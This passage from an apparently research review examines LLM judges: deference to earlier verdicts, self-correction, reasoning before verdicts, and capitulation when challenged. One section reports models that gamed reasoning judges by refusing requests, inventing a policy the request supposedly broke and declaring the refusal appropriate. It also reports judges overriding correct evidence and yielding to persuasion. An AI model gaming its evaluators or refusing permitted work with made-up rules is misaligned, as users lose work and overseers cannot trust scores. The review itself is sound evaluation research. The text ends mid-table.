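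Sonnet's resistance depends partly on the task. In two of the five datasets, the judges were assessing Sonnet's own work, which Brown and colleagues suspect it favored. On the other three, Sonnet overturned 21% of its correct verdicts and Opus overturned 40%, a smaller gap than in the table.

Infobip used failing scores, so its results can't show whether a high score would raise ratings as much as a low one lowers them. Brown and colleagues tested both directions and found that a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success on four of the five datasets. On the database tasks, for example, the rates were 61% and 34%. On software repairs, the false report of success overturned more, at 36% compared with 21%.

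The researchers also tried a much weaker note, from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete. It overturned 8% of right verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Some of the 8% might have changed without any note, because taking the majority of three runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. A second set of runs without a note would have shown how often verdicts change by chance.

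The judges' records of their work suggest why checking didn't protect them. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the agent's work, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models sorted the harmful flips by cause and attributed 75% of Opus's and 67% of Sonnet's to the judge reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it. Other flips came from invented evidence or from a search that stopped too soon. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips and attributed 73% to overrides.

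Longer investigations didn't reliably help. Both Claude judges gave in more often on tasks where they took more steps, while the other two judges gave in less often. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, and hard tasks probably take more of them, so this doesn't show that checking makes a judge more deferential.

The best remedy Brown and colleagues tried was a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict. In a test with Sonnet, it cut the share of right verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. They consider the lost corrections a serious drawback. For a judge with 75% accuracy, though, the instruction prevents a loss of almost 10 percentage points of accuracy and forgoes a gain of 4.5, so it is still worth using when the notes are unreliable.

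### Ownership and deference

These results seem to conflict with the hidden-answer experiment. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed a model's first answer to another model, the model no longer tended to stick with it. But Infobip's earlier scores, which had no named source, and the expert's notes, which came from someone other than the judge, both still changed verdicts.

The conflict disappears if two separate effects are involved: ownership, where a model keeps an answer because it appears as its own, and deference, where it moves towards a verdict from elsewhere. In the hidden-answer experiment, the answer attributed to another model was always the one the model had just chosen itself, so deferring to it would have changed little. The Infobip scores and the expert's notes mostly contradicted what the judge would otherwise have decided, so deferring to them could change the verdict. The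 hidden-answer prompt also described the other model as similar in size, which gave it no special authority, while an expert's opinion carries implied authority.

Kumaran and colleagues found further support for two effects by building a statistical model of their results, with separate terms for the language model seeing its own answer and receiving opposing advice. They fitted the statistical model to answers about general knowledge, and it predicted changes of answer on mathematics problems well. But this doesn't prove that the two terms correspond to separate processes inside the language model.

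Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested ownership and deference against each other. In their debates, several copies of a model answer a question. Each copy then sees its own answer and one from another copy (its "peer") and answers again. When the two answers differ, the researchers count how often the model adopts the peer's answer and how often it keeps its own. They represent the model's existing support for each answer as a number s, and the extra support an answer gains from its source as a weight w:

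chance of adopting the peer's answer = (s_peer + w_peer) / total

chance of keeping its own answer = (s_own + w_own) / total

The total is the combined support for all possible answers, including the extra weights. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (s_peer − s_own) / total + (w_peer − w_own) / total.

The first part of the difference reflects what the model already thought of the two answers, and the second reflects their labels. To isolate the second part, the researchers removed the labels, so that the model couldn't tell which answer was its own and had to give both the same weight. The resulting drop in the difference measures the effect of the labels.

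In 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, the labels made the model favor the peer. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time when it could see the labels. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels made this model switch from right answers to wrong ones 64% less often, and from wrong answers to right ones only 15% less often.

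Both exceptions came from Mistral 7B, which favored its own answers on the mathematics problems and, very slightly, on the medical questions, but favored its peer on the other two benchmarks. A general bias toward one source would not easily explain this difference between tasks.

This experiment measures only the difference between the weights, so a model with a strong attachment to its own answers and an even stronger tendency to defer would get the same result as one with no attachment and a mild tendency to defer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, models saw no competing answer from a peer, and the results show that ownership has some effect. However, the studies used different models and tasks. A firmer test would vary the labels on verdicts shown to a single judge, with some verdicts matching its fresh verdict and others contradicting it.

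If the effects are separate, relabelling a judge's first verdict as a colleague's could replace stubbornness with deference. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a false report that a piece of failed work contained every type of error on a list, and varied the report's named source. Sonnet then marked as present 80% of the error types it had previously left unmarked when the report was attributed to a domain expert, 62% when it had no source and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. The wording varied slightly between versions, which may explain part of the difference, but the report still had considerable influence when attributed to an AI judge. Removing the labels, as Choi and colleagues did, stops a model from favoring one of two visible answers because of its source, but a single visible verdict still influences the model without a label, as Infobip's unattributed scores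 show.

### When an earlier verdict is evidence

A judge can reasonably give some weight to an earlier verdict from another source, just as it can to its own first score. Infobip's scores were random, but the prompt presented them as real, and a real low score would be some evidence of a weak text. The right weight depends on how accurate the earlier verdict is and on whether it tends to be wrong in the same way as the judge's own verdict.

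Let s1 be the typical size of the error in the earlier score, s2 the typical size of the error in the judge's fresh score, and r the correlation between the errors. If neither score is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the earlier score a weight of

w = (s2² − r × s1 × s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2).

If the earlier score's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's own and unrelated to them, the earlier score's weight, w, is 0.2. If the errors are still twice as large but have a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's, w is zero, because the earlier score adds nothing to the judge's own. In a refinement loop, the earlier score should usually get even less weight, because it was given to a draft that the writing model has since changed.

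A similar calculation applies to labels. The classifier in the compliance data was right about half the time. If its errors were split evenly between the two other labels, it would call a prohibited message prohibited 50% of the time and any other message prohibited 25% of the time. A "prohibited" label should therefore double the odds that the message is prohibited, which is close to the weight GPT-4.1 gave the labels it saw. GPT-4.1 had no information about the classifier's accuracy, so this may be a coincidence. But since the weight was about right, much of the harm in the experiment came from showing only wrong labels, and no judge could have known that they were all wrong.

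Showing the classifier's real labels for all 441 messages probably wouldn't have helped either. If a correct label also doubled the odds of a correct verdict, GPT-4.1's correct verdicts on the 219 messages that the classifier got right would have risen from 167 to about 190. That gain of 23 would only have offset the 23 corrections it lost on the other messages. GPT-4.1 and the classifier made too many of the same errors to produce the improvement expected from combining two equally accurate sources.

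An earlier verdict may be easier to weigh if it comes with reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked judges to predict how a model would answer a follow-up question, given its answer to the original one. The judges often just repeated the original answer, but they did so less often when they could also see GPT-4's explanation of it. On follow-up questions written by language models, the reduction was at most 10 percentage points overall, but 20 to 30 points where the original answer was wrong. This is only limited support for including the reasons, because predicting an answer is a different task from judging its quality, and a persuasive explanation can mislead a judge.

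In a system with several models, a shared verdict can influence the writer as well as the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures these effects separately by showing the same peer responses to the model that revises an answer and to the judge that rates the revision. Without separate measurements, an operator can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better answer or a more lenient judge.

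An operator can use an earlier verdict without showing it to the judge by getting a second verdict independently and combining the two, weighted by their measured accuracy and shared errors. This preserves the disagreements, which are the best guide to the cases a person should examine. If the earlier reviewer noticed a specific fault, the operator can ask the judge to check for it without saying that it exists. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the remaining error types when told that errors were present, but 22% to 24% when asked to check for them. The judge can still benefit from being told where to look, since about a third of the corrections in the main experiment came from a check that it had skipped when working without the note.

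## Self-critique without new evidence

Operators often have no earlier reviewer or list of suspected faults, so they can only ask the judge to check its own verdict. The second prompt contains the same texts, the first verdict and a request such as "review your answer", but no new evidence. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

Li breaks the task into three steps: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the error, and producing a better answer. In the swimming pool example, the judge would have to doubt its choice of summary A, notice that A leaves out the condition about a buyer, and switch to B. The last step is easy because B is the only other option. In mathematics, a model can know that its answer is wrong and still fail to find the right one. Most studies of self-correction use mathematics or quiz questions, so they may underestimate how many wrong verdicts a judge could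 correct. They may also underestimate the harm done when a judge doubts a right verdict. A model that doubts a correct sum can redo it and get the same result, but a judge that rejects the right one of two options always ends up with the wrong one.

### An early dispute

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on the mathematics and from 82.0% to 79.5% on common sense. GPT-4's mathematics result is the drop from 191 to 183 right answers that Reitich re-examined.

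Earlier studies had reported large gains, which Huang and colleagues attributed to how the experiments were designed. Some experimenters had used the reference answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 gained 14 points on the common-sense questions. Each question had five options, so even random guessing would improve under the same stopping rule. Another study had given the model fuller instructions in the review than in the original request. When Huang and colleagues put complete instructions in the original request for a constrained writing task, the first attempt scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

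They also point out that a review requires extra calls, which an operator could use in other ways. One round of their procedure takes three calls. Asking another version of GPT-3.5 each mathematics question three times and taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that biased prompts and random sampling were to blame for failures of self-correction. A request to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly says that a snake in tall grass is probably in a field. When told to find problems, it notes that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest". On the common-sense questions, such prompts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 66.3%. Asking whether the answer was correct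 or incorrect lowered it to 72.6%, and a prompt without either word left it at 76.0%.

At a temperature of zero, the neutral prompt raised the average accuracy of all four models in the main test, but only by between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5's improvement on common sense was one question out of 1,221. The reply's results are therefore good evidence that wording caused much of the harm, but weak evidence that the models could find their own mistakes. Sampling explains less of the harm, because Huang and colleagues had also run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature zero, and both still got worse.

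*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is a larger test of wording. Eleven models answered yes-or-no reading comprehension questions, which, like many judging tasks, require a choice between two labels. Each model then reviewed its same first answers under five different prompts. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it least.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

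In Li's experiment on school mathematics, DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, corrected a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. Li calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox" and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A second look will often catch a shallow error such as an arithmetic slip, but a model that makes a deep one, such as misreading the problem, is likely to repeat it. If this is right, reflection will become less useful as judges improve.

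| Model | Accuracy | Called its wrong solution wrong | Corrected it when asked to check | Corrected it after naming the faulty step | Corrected it within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, cites the paradox as one of the limits of self-correction, but the paradox could be due to chance. If DeepSeek-Chat's true correction rate were the same as GPT-3.5's, it would still correct five or fewer of its 30 errors about 15% of the time. Mistakes in the benchmark could also explain it. If the reference answers to five of the 500 problems were wrong, they could account for a sixth of DeepSeek-Chat's errors but no more than 3% of GPT-3.5's, and the models could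 not correct those errors by checking their work.

The evidence about error depth is even weaker. Each model classified its own errors, and Li reports that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. DeepSeek-Chat's three percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the classification must have left some errors out. They would fit a sample of 9, 18 or 27. The comparison between the two weaker models also counts against the depth explanation, because Claude made a much smaller share of shallow errors than GPT-3.5 but corrected slightly more.

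Claude's results suggest that a model can correct an error without detecting it. It called only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions wrong, but corrected 43 when asked to check them, so it had approved at least 28 of the corrected solutions in the detection test. It probably solved these problems again from scratch, which is closer to an independent reassessment than to a review. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret because Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. For a judge with two options, whether checking helps depends on how often it calls a correct verdict wrong.

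Li concludes that pointing to the error makes correction harder for every model, but DeepSeek-Chat's corrections rose from five to eight. The models also guessed where the errors were themselves, so a wrong guess may have directed them to a sound step.

The results over three rounds give the depth hypothesis some support. If an error counts as corrected once any round reaches the right answer, three independent attempts at GPT-3.5's success rate of 27% would correct 61% of its errors. It corrected 68%. Claude corrected 61%, against an expected 64%. DeepSeek-Chat corrected only 20%, against an expected 42%, so it seems to have failed on the same problems each time. That would make its errors more persistent, whether or not they involve deeper reasoning. An operator could check a judge for this by running fresh calls on the items it got wrong. Another look will help if the verdict is wrong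 in one call out of five, but not if it is wrong every time.

Whether an error persists can also depend on how the prompt presents it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave Qwen-72B its own faulty work on 30 mathematics problems. The model corrected 16% of the errors when the work appeared as its own, and 54 percentage points more when the prompt labelled the same text as memory. The errors were identical, so their depth can't explain the difference. The hidden-answer experiment found a similar but smaller ownership effect. However, the study concerns whether a model explicitly flags an error, so Qwen may have noticed some errors in both conditions and mentioned them in only one.

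### Results from newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models at temperature zero. One task was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the list. Another was the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The paper reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the correction rates below are calculated from those counts.

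| Model | SAT: accuracy before review | SAT: errors corrected | BBEH: accuracy before review | BBEH: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 38.2% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 28.8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 35.3% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 80.9% | 9% |

On SAT, the stronger models generally corrected a larger share of their errors, the opposite of Li's paradox. Gemini 3 Pro corrected all of its errors, though it had failed only 3% of the problems. On BBEH, it corrected the smallest share. A strong model's errors therefore aren't always hard to correct. The outcome depends on whether the model can reliably check an answer using a different method from the one that produced it.

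Zhang's figures also go against the paradox. The paper breaks down the results of two models on each of three benchmarks, and the more accurate model in each pair corrected a larger share of its errors. These six cases are illustrations from a study of 29 open-weight models, so they don't establish that more accurate models generally correct a larger share.

Across 82 combinations of model and benchmark, Zhang found that accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39. Some of the gains in the others probably have little to do with finding errors. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the earlier Llama3-8B on such problems. With Zhang's first prompt, the model evidently performed far below its ability, and the revision recovered part of the difference. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in older studies.

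Software can also overstate how often a reviewer confirms its answers. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on Zhang's mathematics test both before and after review, with no helpful or harmful flips. The model had to write KEEP or CHANGE, and the program treated any unclear reply as KEEP. That default accounted for about a third of the kept answers. An operator who sees a judge uphold every verdict should check how many it explicitly confirmed.

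Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH task can be verified, and the average gain from review rose with that rating (a rank correlation of 0.65). Models gained little or nothing on tasks that needed neither verification nor much reasoning, such as recommending a film. This pattern may also apply to judging. Checking whether a summary includes the condition about a buyer is like SAT, because the judge can look for it in the text, while deciding which of two stories is more moving is closer to recommending a film.

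In Codenames, a word game with many acceptable clues and no strictly correct one, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so open-ended tasks don't always lead to needless revision. But a judge that changes nearly every verdict when asked to review it is replacing its judgments rather than reviewing them.

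An operator might get more accurate verdicts by reviewing only some of them. Zhang trained a classifier to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. With another model, the classifier blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls the results exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that every classifier was tested on entirely new questions.

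### Second thoughts within a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they reply, and often return to an answer they have already reached. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 chains from each of eight models and found that more than nine in ten such reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of each model's output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

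The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right and one chain can contain many reflections. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it ran to the end. Reflection therefore recovered 3.8 of the 19.1 points that the first answers had lost, or about a fifth. This estimate is rough, since a small model set the stopping point, which may have been too early on some problems.

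Changes of strategy partway through a solution are rarer and often a bad sign. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million reasoning chains for moments when a model abandons one approach for another, often after a phrase such as "wait, let's re-evaluate", and found such changes in 6.3% of the chains. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% of the time when it didn't.

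Hard problems may both lower accuracy and make a model change course. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the accuracy gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when an attempt is already failing. But it is evidence against treating "wait" as a sign of insight. A judge's reasoning can also contain "wait", and an operator shouldn't trust a verdict more because the judge appeared to correct itself.

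Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each mathematics problem again with a cue to rethink it step by step, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Sampling new answers can't explain this imbalance by itself, so the second pass must have made right answers more likely. It also gave the model more room to work, which could account for part of the gain. On cryptic crosswords, the second pass corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong, close to what sampling new answers would produce. The benefit was greatest when the probabilities behind the first attempt showed that the model was uncertain.

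*FoE* (2026) suggests why late corrections within a chain achieve so little. When the experimenters corrected a later step, the original mistake remained in the text and the model made new errors based on it. Correcting the original mistake greatly reduced the errors that followed. If a judge misreads the article about the pool in its first paragraph of reasoning, rechecking how it weighted accuracy against style won't help, because it assessed both using the misreading.

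### Judges that reason before the verdict

Reasoning helps judges much more when it comes before the verdict. Jayarao and colleagues ran small Qwen 3 judges with and without a reasoning stage, using the same prompts. For the 4B model, reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points, to 90%. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult comparisons between chat answers, and from 77.1% to 96.1% on comparisons that involved reasoning problems.

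More computation alone doesn't explain this. Combining three direct verdicts took three times the computation of one verdict and raised accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons only to 61.7%, while reasoning took less than twice the computation of one verdict. Majority voting worked well in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but there each vote came from a worked solution. Three quick verdicts from the same judge probably reflect the same superficial preference.

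Reasoning also made the 4B judge more consistent when the prompt contained irrelevant cues. With a note that 90% of people preferred one answer, it kept its verdict 91.8% of the time with reasoning and 86.6% without. When the two answers swapped places, it kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. On safety questions, however, the judge scored 95.3% with a detailed list of criteria and no reasoning, but only 87.7% with reasoning and no list. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on safety and on the difficult chat comparisons even with reasoning.

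The order of reasons and decision may matter during a review too. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the common-sense questions without reasoning, and it got 75.4% right. Accuracy fell to 74.8% when the model reviewed its answers by deciding first and then explaining the decision. It rose to 75.9% when the model reasoned before deciding, the same accuracy it reached by reasoning in its first answer with no review. Each change is only seven questions, so chance could explain them, but they suggest that a useful review may supply reasoning missing from the first attempt. If so, an operator could get the same benefit by asking for the reasoning at the start, with no verdict in the prompt to influence it.

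The boundary between reasoning and reflection is less clear inside a chain, because a judge may settle on a provisional verdict early and spend the rest of the chain confirming it. Jayarao and colleagues measured the effect of the whole chain, but Kang and colleagues' method of marking each candidate answer could show how much of a judge's improvement comes before its first provisional verdict. If judges behave like the mathematics models, most of the improvement comes before that point.

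More reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small models judge whether another model's answer was correct, with the reference answer in the prompt. The judges were limited to either 10 tokens (short pieces of text), enough for a one-word verdict, or 8,192. Of the 13 judges that could work both ways, 8 were more accurate with the short limit on mathematics, where comparing a number with the reference takes little thought. On general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the long limit. Qwen3-4B's accuracy, for example, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

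The most striking failure came from a system prompt that told the judge to be strict. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.9% with the short limit and from 87.6% to 75.7% with the long limit. The latter drop is about 7,700 additional wrong verdicts out of 64,824. Laddha and colleagues attribute it to the judge second-guessing correct answers. The overall accuracy doesn't show which verdicts changed, but a strict judge would probably reject more answers, including correct ones.

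| Judge, with up to 8,192 tokens | Accuracy without a persona | Accuracy when told to be strict |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.2% | 87.3% |

Three of these five judges were almost unaffected, so strictness and long reasoning aren't harmful in themselves. Phi-4-mini reasoned its way from the right verdict to a wrong one even though its prompt included the correct answer. A judge reviewing an essay has no reference answer, so there is even less to limit its search for faults.

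Results for scoring open-ended writing are mixed. On a set of conversations, the scores of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that always reasons first, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the reference scores, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. But those reference scores came from two large language models. On news summaries that people had scored, the ordinary Phi-4 did slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.48. The reasoning version's scores may have moved closer to those of other models without moving closer to people's.

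### Training for self-correction

Kang and colleagues tested ways of training models to reflect better. They fine-tuned two models on worked solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection. Repeated checking in the training text may have shown the models several routes to each solution, which they then used on their first attempt.

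Those solutions mostly confirmed answers that were already right, so they offered few examples of correction. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training solutions in which the model corrects a wrong answer, from 0% to 100%. Neither accuracy nor the chance of correcting a wrong answer rose with that share. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of correction was 5.0% when none of the training solutions included one and 5.3% when all of them did.

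Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, had a similar effect. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches the final answer, and a better first attempt may be easier to learn than a better review.

Developers can also train the correction itself, as Kumar and colleagues did with reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept that this shows self-correction can be trained, but they ask whether models learn to reason better or only to produce text that sounds reflective. Measuring corrective and corrupting flips separately would help answer this. A model can improve its record after review by finding more errors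 or by learning to leave its answers alone. If a judge learned only to leave its answers alone, its reflection step would do no harm but would serve no purpose. The reward also requires reference answers, which are plentiful for mathematics and scarce for essays, so a judge would practice mostly on the mistakes that are easiest to check.

Evidence from training judges suggests the same. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges first learned from the larger model's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting, cutting unusable outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. Judges trained with reinforcement learning alone were less effective.

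After this training, reasoning and direct judges agreed with the larger model about equally well on a fixed test, but they differed when the researchers used them to train other models to write. Models trained under direct judges earned higher and higher scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Models trained under reasoning judges scored highly with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, but some did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. With this strategy, a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

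## Reconsidering under challenge

People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they believe, so the question is some evidence of a mistake, even if it points to no particular fault. The strength of that evidence depends on who is asking. Suppose a reviewer questions 60% of a judge's wrong verdicts and 20% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, a question from this reviewer triples the odds that the verdict is wrong. A judge that was 70% confident in its verdict should then drop to 44% and change it, while one that was 90% confident should drop to 75% and keep it.

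An operator who questions every verdict, right or wrong, provides no evidence that a particular verdict is wrong. But the operator's message may look exactly like the reviewer's, and a judge that treats the two alike will give up correct verdicts without good reason.

### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Are You Sure?* that models could learn from their training data to capitulate when challenged. Challenges may be rare in that data, and those that appear may mostly follow real mistakes, so a model could learn that a challenge means it was wrong.

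The FlipFlop experiment set the pattern for later measurements. Ten models answered classification questions, received a short challenge that contained no argument, and then confirmed or changed their answers. Over 67,640 conversations, they changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but accuracy still fell because the models usually had more right answers to begin with.

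Asking the model whether it was absolutely certain changed 24% of its answers, while expressing disagreement before asking changed 57%. Neither message contained any information about the question, but open disagreement is a stronger sign of a mistake.

Laban and colleagues tested their explanation by training a small model, Mistral 7B, on conversations in which the challenged answer was right half the time. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy after a challenge, compared with 9.5 for the original model, but versions trained on a single task lost more than the original. The best version's improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because practice at keeping right answers might reduce the loss whatever its original cause.

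*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models to find the stage of training at which capitulation appears. The versions ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished chatbots. When an objection gave no reason or alternative answer, base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up right answers more often than its base model did, at every level of certainty. This kind of capitulation therefore seems to come mainly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

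### What the challenge contains

A challenge can express disagreement, offer a different answer, or do both. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effects of disagreement and of a different answer by sending different follow-up messages after the same first answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions, 119 of which it had answered correctly at first.

| Follow-up message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
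|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Objection with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| Wrong alternative, with no objection | 77 | 1 |
| Right answer, with no objection | 10 | 57 |

Tran blames the automatic scoring for most losses like the ten in the last row. The neutral request may have changed so little because it included an instruction to keep the answer unless the model was sure it was wrong.

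After a bare objection, the model gave up 60% of its right answers and corrected only 15% of its wrong ones. The objection gave it a reason to change its answer but no help in finding another, and most other answers to a trivia question are wrong.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared objections that name an alternative answer with objections that don't. Naming one raised the share of final answers that matched the objector's by 14 to 50 percentage points. Some increase is unsurprising, since a model can't deliberately follow an alternative it hasn't seen. But when a judge has only two labels, even a bare objection implies the other label, so it may put more pressure on that judge than on one choosing a score.

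### A ladder of pressure

*Jagged Judges* tested nine models from four companies on 14 judging tasks. The models decided whether responses were safe, whether texts were toxic, whether a person or a model had written a passage, and whether answers to political questions hedged or refused. They did each task once with two labels and once on a five-point scale. On the five-point scale, a move of at least two points counted as a flip.

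Trivial changes, such as repeating the call or adding a random string to the prompt, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Challenges had a much larger effect. The table gives the average share of verdicts that had flipped after one challenge and after ten.

| Type of challenge | Two labels, after one | Two labels, after ten | Five points, after one | Five points, after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
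| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Argument from an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Several reviewers who disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All of the above in rotation | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper summarizes these results as flip rates of 25–71% under scripted challenges and 62–91% under the persuader, a separate model that adapts each message to the conversation. Both ranges show how the flip rate, averaged over the nine judges, varied across tasks. The scripted range matches the results for the disagreeing reviewers on two-label tasks. Milder scripts flipped fewer verdicts, and on one five-point task the counterargument flipped only 2%.

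The range for the persuader counts a verdict as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded, so a judge had to resist all three. The table averages over the persuaders, which makes the comparison fairer. After ten turns, the persuader flipped more verdicts than the disagreeing reviewers did, by 11 percentage points with two labels and 5 points on the five-point scale.

The message from the invented reviewers contained three arguments for the opposite verdict, each written by a different model, while the ordinary counterargument contained only one. Attributing a single argument to an expert added about two points on the first turn with two labels, and less than one point on the five-point scale. The extra arguments may therefore have influenced the judges more than the apparent majority did.

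### Two labels and five points

On the first turn, mild doubt flipped 14% of two-label verdicts and almost none on the five-point scale. The strict definition of a flip explains part of this difference, since a change from 4 to 3 doesn't count. The rest may arise because doubt about a score doesn't indicate which other score to choose.

The gap narrowed as the pressure continued. Most two-label verdicts that flipped did so on the first turn, while scores moved gradually until they had changed enough to count as flipped. An operator who tests a scoring judge with a single challenge may therefore overestimate how well it will resist pressure in a long exchange.

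The direction of the flips also depended on the scale. When the judges were deciding who had written a passage, 62% of two-label flips went towards "AI-generated", compared with 40% of flips on the five-point scale. In general, the judges moved towards the stricter verdict with two labels and towards the more lenient one on the five-point scale. *Jagged Judges* suggests that scores can drift gradually towards leniency, while a label can only change completely. Another possible explanation is that the judges' first verdicts were mostly lenient when they had two labels. A flip can only move away from the first verdict, so most flips would then go towards strictness.

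### Which judges and verdicts give way

The next table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when the researchers repeated the same call, and how often it did so under challenge, averaged over tasks and types of challenge. It also shows which judges had a reasoning stage switched on.

| Judge | Reasoning stage | Changed on repetition | Changed under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | Yes | 11.7% | 19% |
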